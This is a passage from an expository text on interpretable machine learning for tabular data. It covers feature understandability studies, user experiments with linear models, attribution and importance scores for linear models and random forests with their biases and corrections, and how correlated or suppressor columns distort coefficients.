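In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) worked with 1,440 participants to develop two questionnaires that measure how well people think they understand a column, one for numerical columns and one for categories. They define a column as understandable when people think they know what it means and how it was measured, and can see why it would help predict the outcome. These two parts correspond roughly to "understandable" and "meaningful" in the list above. For example, someone refused a loan will probably understand "income" but may wonder what a column called "character" contains. The questionnaires do not test whether people's understanding is correct.

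In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to choose columns. They trained random forests to predict which telephone customers would leave and which patients smoked. For each task, one forest used the five most informative columns, and another used the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, choosing by understandability replaced two blood measurements, creatinine and an enzyme called GTP, with age and weight.

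Using understandable columns instead of informative ones hardly changed balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions in each of the two groups. For smoking, it was 75.4% with the informative columns and 75.5% with the understandable ones. For customers, it was 75.4% and 75.3%. The researchers had already limited both sets to five columns to keep the explanations short. That limit lowered accuracy more, at least for smoking, where forests with all 24 columns averaged 83%.

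The researchers then turned the forests' attributions into short written explanations. When 60 people compared explanations of the same prediction, they chose the version with understandable columns 62% of the time for customers and 67% of the time for smoking. But when another 59 people rated explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, the two versions' average ratings differed by only about 1 point for customers and 0.1 for smoking, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups only reported their impressions, and the researchers didn't test whether they understood the explanations.

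People's stated confidence in a model can be a poor guide to how closely they follow its predictions. In the first of the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the coefficients of a two-column model said they were more confident in its predictions than people who saw an eight-column model without coefficients, but they did not follow the predictions any more closely.

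The design separates the effects of a model's presentation from those of its accuracy, because the two-column and eight-column models gave the same predictions for the apartments on which the researchers compared the groups. Every participant also saw all eight facts about each apartment, even if the model used only two. There were four experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing coefficients make people worse at correcting large errors? |
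|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People guessed the model's output before seeing it | Yes, for the most unusual apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes, for the most unusual apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | People skipped the guessing step, and half got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

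Seeing two coefficients helped people guess the model's output, but those who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. The gap between the best and worst groups in the first experiment was $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. The researchers noticed the poor results with eight coefficients only after the experiments, but the same pattern appeared in the second one. Slack and colleagues similarly found that people made more mistakes working out a model's output as the number of arithmetic operations rose.

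Using fewer columns did not clearly help people catch the model's mistakes. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The prediction was $1.5 million, and people who saw the two coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one. The model clearly helped on ordinary apartments, where participants would have done even better by copying its predictions.

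Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only members of the public, using one type of model and one subject area. Experts might notice more, and other displays might distract people less. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that 25 people answered questions more accurately with a new kind of additive model than with an established kind. The new kind can show different effects for a column under different conditions. However, everyone used the new kind first and had a warm-up with it, so the comparison is weak evidence about which display is better.

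The apartment experiments all used columns that participants already understood, such as the number of bathrooms. Anyone who caught the error presumably relied on that knowledge. If the columns had been labeled a to e, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, participants could still have calculated the price but would have had no reason to doubt it. Familiar columns can also make a correct reading of the model look like a mistake. In the eight-column model, the coefficient for total rooms was negative because that column overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspected that the negative sign had put some participants off.

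## How linear models, trees and forests assign credit to columns

Overlap between columns, which made the coefficient for total rooms negative, complicates every way of assigning credit. Credit is easier to understand without overlap, so we first assume that the columns are uncorrelated and knowing an applicant's debt ratio gives no information about their late payments or any other column.

An attribution is a number that measures how much a column contributed. A local attribution helps explain one prediction, such as the high risk a model gave a particular applicant. A global attribution describes the whole model, for example how much it relies on late payments across all applicants.

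### Local credit in a linear model

A linear model predicts f(x) = b + Σ β_i x_i. Write μ_i for the average value of column i. Because the model is a sum, its average prediction is b + Σ β_i μ_i, and subtracting this from the prediction for one case gives

f(x) − average prediction = Σ β_i (x_i − μ_i)

Subtracting the average prediction from this one cancels the constant b and leaves one term per column. The local attribution of column i is that term, β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the column's coefficient times the difference between its value in this case and its average. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the two predictions.

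Suppose a lender has fitted a logistic regression with three columns, this time writing the debt ratio as a percentage. One applicant's attributions, in log-odds of default, are as follows:

| Column | Coefficient | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 × (4 − 1) = 1.2 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 0.03 | 50 | 30 | 0.03 × (50 − 30) = 0.6 |
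| Account age (years) | −0.1 | 3 | 8 | −0.1 × (3 − 8) = 0.5 |

The total is 2.3, and e^2.3 is about 10, so this applicant's odds of default are about ten times those of someone with average values in every column. If the average applicant has a 5% chance of default, or odds of 1 to 19, this applicant has odds of about 10 to 19, or a 34% chance. Each column multiplies the odds by its own factor, 3.32 for late payments, 1.82 for debt ratio and 1.65 for account age.

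Without subtracting the average, account age would contribute −0.1 × 3 = −0.3, and the applicant's three-year-old account would appear to reduce the risk, because it would be compared with an account opened today. Compared with the average account, which is eight years old, it raises the risk. A refused applicant might prefer a comparison with the people the lender accepted. If accepted applicants average half a late payment, the attribution for late payments rises from 1.2 to 1.4, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A lender who gives attributions as reasons should therefore state which comparison they use.

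### Why raw coefficients are a poor ranking

Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, suggest that linear models may be the one case where importance is easy to define, because the size of a coefficient is a simple measure of it. Ranking the columns by coefficient size instead of using the attributions works only if the columns share a scale.

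The essay *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives a linear model of car prices that starts at $3,000, adds $2,000 if the car is electric, subtracts $450 for every year it has been on the market, and includes a few smaller terms. Being electric has the largest coefficient, but ten years on the market changes the price more, lowering it by $4,500. If the seller counted months instead of years, the $450 coefficient would become $37.50, but every predicted price would stay the same. Likewise, if a lender wrote the debt ratio as a fraction instead of a percentage, its coefficient would be 3 instead of 0.03, and debt would seem to matter more than late payments. The attribution would still be 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6, because the units cancel.

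A fairer global score multiplies each coefficient by the column's standard deviation, σ_i. When the columns are uncorrelated, the variance of the model's output splits into one part per column:

variance of f = Σ β_i² σ_i²

Suppose the standard deviations in the loan example are 1.5 late payments, 15 percentage points of debt ratio and 5 years of account age. The three parts are then 0.36, 0.20 and 0.25, so late payments account for about 44% of the variation in predicted log-odds, debt ratio for 25% and account age for 31%.

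These shares depend on the applicants as well as the model. If the lender stopped accepting applications from people with many late payments, the late-payment column would have a smaller standard deviation and therefore a smaller share, even if its coefficient stayed the same.

A column can also have a low global score but matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose the lender adds a yes-or-no column for past bankruptcy, with a coefficient of 3, and 1% of applicants have a past bankruptcy. The column contributes only 0.09 to the variance, less than half as much as debt ratio. But for an applicant with a past bankruptcy, its attribution is 3 × (1 − 0.01) = 2.97, which is more than the other three columns contributed together in the table above.

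### Replacing the lines with curves

A linear model gives the fourth late payment the same weight as the first. An additive model uses a curve f_i(x_i) instead, so the first late payment could add 0.9 to the log-odds and the fourth only 0.1. The local attribution is then the height of the curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. A reader can find this number on a graph instead of multiplying, and the attributions still add up exactly to the applicant's log-odds minus the average log-odds.

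Räz describes backfitting, a common way to fit the curves. The software starts with rough guesses for all the curves, refits each one in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. As in a linear model, the effect of changing one column does not depend on the values in the other columns.

Whether a pattern is additive can depend on the scale. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives the example of a gemstone market with these prices:

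| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $300 |
| Blue | $200 | $600 |

The columns interact when price is measured in dollars. Being blue adds $100 to a small stone and $300 to a big one, so colour has no single effect. But blue stones always cost twice as much as red ones of the same size, and big stones cost three times as much as small ones of the same colour. A model of the logarithm of price can therefore give each column a fixed effect. Logistic regression similarly adds effects in log-odds instead of probabilities.

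Some interactions remain on any sensible scale. For example, debt might matter only for people who also pay late. An additive model cannot represent such an interaction unless someone adds a column for the combination.

### Reading one path through a tree

Räz notes that even fairly small decision trees can contain interactions among several columns, and that people can still follow these interactions because each one is a sequence of yes-or-no decisions.

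Suppose a lender trains a tree on 100 past loans, half of which ended in default. The applicant with four late payments and a debt ratio of 50% takes this path:

| Group | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| More than two late payments | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |
| More than two late payments and a debt ratio above 45% | 25 | 24 | 96% |

The tree predicts a 96% chance of default, and the path can serve as the reason: the applicant has more than two late payments and a debt ratio above 45%. No question on this path uses account age, so it is not part of the reason. The path also shows what would have changed the prediction. With two late payments instead of four, the applicant would have joined the other 60 borrowers, of whom 15 (25%) defaulted.

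Each column on a path can also get numerical credit for how much its question changes the prediction. The first question raised the predicted risk from 50% to 87.5%, so late payments get 37.5 percentage points. The second raised it to 96%, so debt ratio gets 8.5 points. As in the linear model, the baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction.

Unlike in the linear model, this credit depends on the order of the questions. Suppose that half of all borrowers pay late, half have high debts, and the two are unrelated. The default rate is 90% for people with both problems and 10% for everyone else, which makes 30% overall. If a tree starts with late payments, its prediction for a borrower with both problems goes from 30% to 50% and then to 90%, so late payments get 20 points and debt gets 40. If the tree starts with debt, debt gets 20 points and late payments get 40, even though both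 trees make the same prediction for every borrower. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging over all possible orders.

### How much one split achieves

The training procedure needs a measure of how well a question separates the outcomes. A common choice is Gini impurity, which is the chance that two loans drawn at random from a group (putting the first back before drawing the second) have different outcomes. If a share p of the group defaulted,

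Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

It is 0 when all the loans ended the same way and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. For the question about late payments, the calculation goes as follows:

| Group | Loans | Defaults | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 50 | 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Two late payments or fewer | 60 | 15 | 1 − 0.25² − 0.75² = 0.375 |
| More than two | 40 | 35 | 1 − 0.875² − 0.125² = 0.21875 |

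Weighting the impurities of the two new groups by group size gives 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.21875 = 0.3125, a drop of 0.1875 from the original 0.5. Training keeps the question with the largest drop.

### From one tree to hundreds

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that a column's influence in a single tree corresponds to its position. A question at the top affects every case, while one near the bottom affects only a few. In a forest, the same column may come first in one tree, fifth in another and nowhere in a third, with a different cut-off each time it appears.

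A forest is also far too large for a person to follow. One with 500 balanced trees of 64 leaves each contains 31,500 questions. Working out one prediction by hand means answering six questions in each tree, or 3,000 in all, and then averaging the 500 results. Each of the 500 paths is a readable reason, but the reasons differ, and some point towards repayment.

*Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* identifies interaction between columns, rather than the number of trees, as the main reason boosted trees are hard to read. If every tree contained just one question, a person could add up the effects of all the questions about late payments in a single graph, then do the same for debt ratio. Because boosted trees add up their outputs, the result would be an additive model with stepped curves, however many trees it had. The same holds for a forest, which averages its trees' outputs. In deeper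 trees, the effect of a question about debt depends on the answers that came before it, so the effects can't be separated by column in this way.

*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) notes that forests often beat deep learning on small and medium-sized tables, which are common in science because data is expensive to collect, and that researchers then hope to draw scientific insights from the forests. A forest is hard to read directly, so researchers use importance scores instead, of which two kinds are standard.

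### Impurity importance

Impurity importance adds up the reductions that training has already calculated:

1. For every split in a tree, take the drop in impurity and multiply it by the share of the tree's training cases that reached the split.
2. Add up these amounts for all the splits that use a given column.
3. Average the totals over all the trees in the forest.

In the small loan tree, all 100 loans reached the question about late payments, so that column gets credit for the full 0.1875 reduction in impurity. Only 40 loans reached the question about debt ratio. That question reduced their impurity by about 0.024, so debt ratio gets 0.4 × 0.024, or roughly 0.01. If the tree has no other questions, late payments receive about 95% of the credit.

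The score takes almost no computation, and according to Zhou and Hooker it is the default for nearly every tree-based model in Python. It applies only to trees because it is a sum over splits, which other models don't have.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance treats the model as a box that produces predictions, so it works for any model. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the guide to a widely used Python library, sets out the procedure:

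1. Measure how well the trained model predicts on a set of cases.
2. Shuffle one column among the cases, so that each applicant gets somebody else's number of late payments, and leave everything else alone.
3. Measure the performance of the same model again, without retraining it.
4. Repeat the shuffling several times. The average loss of performance is the column's importance.

Each tree in a random forest trains on a random resample that leaves out about a third of the cases. These out-of-bag cases can be used to test the tree. Breiman's original version of permutation importance shuffles a column among only these cases, measures how much worse the tree does, and averages the result over all the trees.

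The guide's own example uses a linear model of diabetes with ten columns. On held-out patients, the model explained 0.356 of the variance in the outcome. Four columns had scores clearly above zero:

| Shuffled column | Average drop in share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| s5 | 0.204 |
| BMI | 0.176 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 |
| Sex | 0.056 |

These drops add up to 0.524, which is more than the model explained in the first place. One reason is that shuffling does more damage than removing information. If a patient's true value is x and the shuffled value is x′, a linear model's prediction shifts by β(x′ − x). Both values vary independently with variance σ², so the average squared error rises by

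2β²σ²

as long as the model's errors are unrelated to the column. Replacing everyone's value with the average would cost only β²σ². With uncorrelated columns, permutation importance therefore ranks the columns of a linear regression in the same order as the variance shares above, but doubles the amounts. The score measures how much this model suffers from wrong values, not how well a new model would do without the column.

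The score also depends on the measure of performance. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, switching to average percentage error removed sex from the list. According to the guide, a column with little importance to a bad model might also be very important to a good one.

This method depends heavily on columns being uncorrelated, because a model can partly make up for a shuffled column if another column carries the same information. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) devised a correction for this overlap in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* and tried it on measurements of wheat kernels. The correction changed the scores of several columns but not the score for kernel asymmetry, because asymmetry was almost unrelated to the other measurements.

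### The advantage of having many cut-offs

Even when the columns are uncorrelated, impurity importance is seriously biased towards some types of column. Strobl and colleagues generated 120 cases with a random yes-or-no outcome and five columns, one numerical and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the columns had anything to do with the outcome, so all five should have received similar scores. Over 1,000 repetitions, impurity importance strongly favoured the numerical column and the ones with many categories.

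Training a tree compares columns by the best split each one offers. A column with k categories can divide the cases in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which gives one way for two categories, seven for four and 511 for ten. A numerical column with 120 different values offers 119 cut-offs. By chance alone, the best of 119 attempts will usually look better than a single attempt. Statisticians face the same problem when someone tests many hypotheses and reports only the most impressive result.

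Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category column informative, with outcome rates of 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify it. The column's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been useless.

Permutation importance did better. Useless columns scored close to zero on average, as they should. But the scores of columns with many categories varied more from one run to the next, so a useless column could still come first by luck. The table shows how often the informative column got the highest permutation importance of the five, where guessing would be right 20% of the time:

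| Outcome rates in the two categories | Standard forest | Forest with unbiased splits |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

The forests in the last column use cforest, which chooses the column for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. Strobl and colleagues also trained each tree on a random 63% of the cases, without repeats. Standard resampling draws some cases two or three times, which exaggerates accidental patterns, especially in columns with many small categories. With outcome rates of 30% and 70%, these changes also reduced the prediction error from 40% to 34%, where the lowest possible error was 30%.

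The same bias appears in real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to American census records and trained a forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third by impurity importance, ahead of most of the columns on education, work and family. The top three also included a survey weight, which records how many people each row represents and which there is little reason to expect to predict income. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a column of random numbers also ranks among the most important for predicting who survived the *Titanic*. Its permutation importance on held-out passengers is about zero, while sex and ticket class rank highest.

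People who engineer columns can unintentionally influence a tree's importance scores. Changing a column's units doesn't affect the tree, but changing how finely the column divides the applicants does. A debt ratio recorded to a tenth of a percent has hundreds of possible cut-offs, while the same ratio sorted into low, medium and high has two. Grouping values into meaningful bands can therefore make a column easier to read but lower its impurity importance, partly for reasons unrelated to lost information.

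### Corrections

The bias resembles overfitting. Training chooses a split because it reduces impurity on the training cases, and impurity importance then grades the split on those same cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, made the connection exact. They proved that a column's impurity importance in a tree equals the average, over the training cases, of

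(the column's contribution to the prediction) × (the outcome)

where the contribution is the kind of credit that the loan tree gave to each step of a path. In that tree, late payments contributed +0.375 for 40 borrowers, 35 of whom defaulted, and −0.25 for the other 60, 15 of whom defaulted. Counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, the average is (35 × 0.375 − 15 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.09375. This is half of 0.1875, because Li and colleagues measure impurity by variance, which for yes-or-no outcomes is half the Gini impurity.

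The formula suggests calculating the average over each tree's out-of-bag cases instead. A useless column's contributions will match the training outcomes because training fitted them to those outcomes, but they shouldn't match outcomes the tree wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues report that this version often separated relevant columns from useless ones with an AUC 5–10% higher than other scores achieved.

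They also showed why forests, which usually consist of deep trees, are especially prone to the problem. An upper limit on the expected total importance of useless columns grows with tree depth and shrinks as the minimum leaf size increases. Every split on training data reduces impurity or leaves it unchanged, so useless columns in a deep tree with tiny leaves have many chances to gain importance and can never lose it.

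Zhou and Hooker objected that this correction only reduces the bias, and proposed one that gives useless columns an expected score of zero. For classification, they replace p² in the Gini formula with p × p′, where p is the share of defaults among the training cases and p′ is the share among new cases, and make the same change for repayments. Suppose a random column splits 100 evenly mixed loans into two equal groups, with default rates of 60% and 40% by chance. Standard Gini impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.48, so the column scores 0.02. Among new loans, both groups have a default rate of about 50%. The corrected impurity of the first group is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second group's is also 0.5, so the column scores zero.

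In one simulation, one of ten columns was informative. It was a yes-or-no column that moved the chance of a positive outcome only from 45% to 55%. With trees ten questions deep, standard impurity importance ranked this column last in all 100 repetitions, while the corrected score gave it an average rank of 1.7.

Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, used another approach, building on a method Sandri and Zuccolotto published in 2008. Both methods compare each column with a shuffled copy of itself. The copy has just as many possible cut-offs but no relationship with the outcome, so any importance it receives is due to chance. Subtracting the copy's importance from the original's gives an estimate of the column's real contribution. Sandri and Zuccolotto added all the copies to the table and repeated the process up to 300 times, which was slow. Nembrini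 and colleagues grow one forest in which any split can use either an original column or its copy. They recommend training a separate forest for prediction, since some splits in this one use shuffled values.

Corrected impurity importance is fast enough for very large tables. On 364 people with 380,157 genetic markers each, standard impurity importance took about 7 minutes, the corrected version 9 minutes and permutation importance 6 hours. In a test on DNA sequences where the outcome depended on a boundary at a known position, the corrected scores peaked around that boundary and had a correlation of 0.995 with the permutation scores.

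These remedies have existed for years, but people have to know to look for them. The scikit-learn guide still warns that impurity importance is "strongly biased", and the release notes for *Version 1.9* (2026) list no corrected measure among the changes to its forests. People who use scikit-learn's default score can at least add a column of random numbers and distrust every column that ranks below it.

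### Attribution without transparency

Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the labels, so that defaults count as repayments and repayments as defaults. A forest trained on the swapped data can make the same splits as the original forest and reach the opposite conclusion about every applicant. Its impurity importance will be the same, because a group that is 90% defaults is as mixed as one that is 90% repayments. Its permutation importance will also be the same, because it makes as many mistakes as the original forest both before and after a column is shuffled.

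Importance scores therefore cannot provide what Räz means by understanding a model, which is knowing what function it computes. They omit the direction and shape of each effect, and they don't separate what a column does alone from what it does in combination with others. Strobl and colleagues see an advantage in permutation importance capturing both kinds of effect, since it can reveal a column that matters only alongside others, but a single number cannot show which kind is present. The coefficients of the credit formula and the path through the loan tree show all of this.

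Local contributions show whether each column raised or lowered a particular prediction. Since each tree's prediction is a baseline plus one contribution per column, a forest's prediction is the average baseline plus each column's average contribution. Sun's *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure* provides software that calculates these contributions. A lender could use them to tell an applicant that late payments added 20 percentage points to the forest's estimate, which is close to the kind of explanation the child-welfare screeners wanted. But the applicant could not work out from the 20 points how the estimate would change with one fewer late payment, which they could read directly from the coefficient in the linear model.

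A forest thus assigns credit to columns without being transparent about how it uses them. People can make sense of its scores because the columns have names. Someone who sees "late payments" at the top of a ranking naturally draws on what they already know and assumes that more late payments mean more risk. They are probably right, but the score doesn't show the direction of the effect. With the pneumonia data that Lipton described, a high score for asthma would suggest that asthma raises the predicted risk, but asthmatic patients in the data died less often.

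Readers learn very little from importance scores when the columns lack meaningful names. A forest trained on images of digits can rank all 784 pixels, and that ranking is as well defined as a ranking of loan columns, but a pixel's name doesn't describe anything beyond its position. In the diabetes example, the column with the highest score is labelled only "s5". It is one of six blood measurements, and a reader who doesn't know which one can tell that the model relies on it more than on BMI, but not what it has to do with diabetes.

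## Why correlated columns make coefficients hard to read

Columns in real tables are usually correlated, and hand-engineering adds to the correlation because people often compute several columns from the same raw record. A heart-rate log might supply a mean, a median and a maximum, and a patient whose heart beats fast all day will have high values for all three. Suppose patients' typical heart rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, and each patient's 24 hourly readings vary independently around that rate with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a normal distribution, the mean and the maximum have a correlation of about 0.97.

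Formulas also create overlap, for example when a table lists BMI beside height and weight. On a logarithmic scale the overlap is exact:

ln(BMI) = ln(weight) − 2 × ln(height)

Similarly, the size, width and length columns in the telescope data all come from one cleaned image, and the child-welfare model had columns for both age and age group. Other correlations exist in the world itself, so defining the columns carefully doesn't remove them. For example, people with heavy debts tend to pay late.

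### Two copies of one column

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical copies of x, and the outcome is y = 2x. The model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ then equals (β₁ + β₂)x, so it is perfect whenever the two coefficients add up to 2:

| β₁ | β₂ | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both columns matter equally |
| 2 | 0 | Only x₁ matters |
| 5 | −3 | x₂ lowers the outcome |

All three models make the same prediction for every case, and their attributions add up to the same total, but the division of that total between the columns is arbitrary. This is the exception to the proof that training a linear regression reaches a single best solution.

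Software can break the tie by adding a penalty for large coefficients to the model's error. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 2 for the first row, 4 for the second and 34 for the third. It therefore gives both columns the same coefficient, shrunk slightly below 1. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 2, 2 and 8, so it rules out the third row but leaves the first two tied.

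Lasso does select one of two near-duplicates. Suppose x₂ is x₁ plus a small measurement error, and y still equals 2x₁. Moving some of the coefficient from x₁ to x₂ leaves lasso's penalty unchanged but adds x₂'s error to the predictions, so lasso keeps x₁ and drops x₂. Ridge still splits the coefficient almost equally, because the smaller sum of squared coefficients outweighs the small added error. In real data both copies usually contain errors, and lasso may keep whichever happened to match the outcomes better in that sample, so a coefficient of zero doesn't show that a column is unrelated to the outcome. This may be why age could contribute nothing in the child-welfare lasso.

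Ridge's equal division depends on the columns' units. If a table lists account age in both years and months, and y is twice the age in years, the coefficients that fit y exactly with the smallest sum of squared coefficients are about 0.014 for years and 0.166 for months. The months column accounts for 99% of the prediction. Standardizing the columns first restores the equal split, but that split still comes from the penalty, not the data.

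Additive models have the same problem in a wider form, because a curve over one column can imitate a curve over another. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrated this with seven invented columns, of which only X₁, X₅ and X₆ affected the outcome directly. X₅ was the square of X₃ plus a little noise. They fitted additive models to three sets of columns:

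| Columns in the model | Typical error on test cases |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.528 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.539 |

Random noise in the outcome alone accounts for an error of 0.5, and results varied by about 0.01 between training runs. These errors don't show that X₅ belongs in the model and X₃ doesn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one such model may be enough for automating decisions, but that people who want to learn about the data should examine several.

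### Inflated standard errors

Columns that overlap without being exact copies have a single best pair of coefficients, but a sample may give only a rough estimate of it. To estimate the coefficient of x₁, a regression can use only the variation in x₁ that x₂ does not predict. If the two columns have a correlation of ρ, that leftover variation is 1 − ρ² of the total. The variance of the estimated coefficient therefore grows by the variance inflation factor:

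1 / (1 − ρ²)

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, grows by the square root of this factor:

| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

Suppose two columns are uncorrelated, and one has a coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. If the columns had a correlation of 0.9 instead, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, and the coefficient's sign would be uncertain. Recovering the original precision would take about 5.3 times as many cases. With more than two columns, ρ² is replaced by the share of a column's variance that the other columns together can predict, so a column can have a large inflation factor without being strongly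 correlated with any single other column.

When two columns are positively correlated, their combined effect is easier to estimate than their separate effects. If both columns are standardized and have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated sum of their coefficients is proportional to 2/(1 + ρ). The difference between the coefficients determines how the combined effect is split between the columns, and the variance of its estimate is proportional to 2/(1 − ρ). As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the first expression falls from 2 to about 1.05, while the second rises from 2 to 20.

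Predictions usually remain accurate because in most cases both columns are high or both are low, and the prediction then depends mainly on the sum of their coefficients. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging study that used 96 images, similarly reports that overlap between its models' inputs made the weights less stable but did not reduce performance.

### Holding the others fixed

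People usually read a coefficient as the change in the prediction when one column rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that using coefficients to judge each column's contribution assumes the columns are uncorrelated. The usual reading is arithmetically correct for any linear model, but it may describe a comparison that never occurs. For example, nobody's BMI can change while their height and weight stay the same.

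Other comparisons are possible but mean something unexpected. If a patient's mean heart rate rises while the maximum stays fixed, the patient's readings have moved closer to their peak. Suppose a model computes

risk score = 0.05 × maximum − 0.02 × mean

A reader might conclude that a faster heart lowers the risk. But the same model can also be written as

risk score = 0.03 × mean + 0.05 × (maximum − mean)

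Each patient gets the same score from both versions, but the coefficient of the mean changes sign. In the first version, it is the change in score per unit of the mean among patients with the same maximum, and in the second, among patients whose maximum is the same distance above their mean. In the heart-rate example at the start of this section, the mean and this distance are uncorrelated, so replacing the maximum with the distance would remove the correlation between the columns without losing information.

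Mumuni and Mumuni describe commonality analysis, which reports the explained variance that columns share instead of dividing it among them. If two standardized columns have a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome is their sum, each column alone explains 95% of the outcome's variance and both together explain 100%. The method reports 5% as unique to each column and the remaining 90% as shared.

### Signs that depend on which columns are present

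Adding or removing a column can also reverse a sign, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu. These invented numbers show how that can happen when the added column identifies high-risk people:

| Group | Vaccinated people | Flu rate | Unvaccinated people | Flu rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 800 | 12% | 200 | 20% |
| Low-risk | 200 | 3% | 800 | 5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10.2% | 1,000 | 8.0% |

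Vaccinated people have lower flu rates within each group but a higher rate overall, because most of them are high-risk. A linear regression with only a vaccination column gives it a coefficient of +2.2 percentage points. If the analyst adds a column for being high-risk, the coefficient of vaccination becomes −5 points and the new column gets +12. The share of high-risk people is 80% among the vaccinated and 20% among the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6, which accounts for the whole gap:

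−5 + 12 × 0.6 = 2.2

Without the risk column, the vaccination coefficient includes part of that column's effect. Both coefficients are correct for their own tables. The positive one is the right one for predicting who will catch flu from vaccination status alone, but someone deciding whether to get vaccinated needs the comparison within risk groups.

Experts may reject a model because of such signs. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) reports that correlation gives many linear models signs that conflict with experts' views, and that some researchers respond by constraining the signs during training. That can help when a sign is wrong because the sample is small. But in the flu example, forbidding a positive sign would only set the vaccination coefficient to zero. The model would look more reasonable but would still lack the column that explains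 the pattern.

### Suppressor columns

A column can even have a large coefficient when it is completely unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and wants to know their body weight. The scale shows body weight plus clothes, and the clinic also records the weight of the clothes, which we assume is unrelated to body weight. Write z for body weight and n for the weight of the clothes:

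x₁ = z + n
x₂ = n
y = z

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ gives

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)n

This equals z for every patient only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The clothes column gets a coefficient as large in magnitude as the scale reading's, although by itself it does not help predict body weight. Such a column is called a suppressor because it cancels noise in another column. Unlike the coefficients of duplicate columns, these coefficients are unique, so collecting more data would not change them.

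If z and n have equal variance, x₁ alone explains half the variance in y, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. Commonality analysis gives a shared part of −50%, and Mumuni and Mumuni note that negative values may indicate suppression. Dropping x₂ because it explains nothing alone would halve the variance the model explains.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the same derivation to warn brain researchers against reading classifier weights as showing where a mental process happens. One sensor might pick up both a brain signal and the heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier can give the second sensor a large weight to cancel the heartbeat, so a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place. The problem also affects engineered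 columns. If a classifier subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it, both periods get large weights, even though the earlier one cannot contain a response to the stimulus.

In another example from the same paper, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Part of that difference is due to scale. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation gives about 1.8 for the informative channel and 0.8 for the other, so the uninformative channel's scaled weight is smaller but still far from zero.

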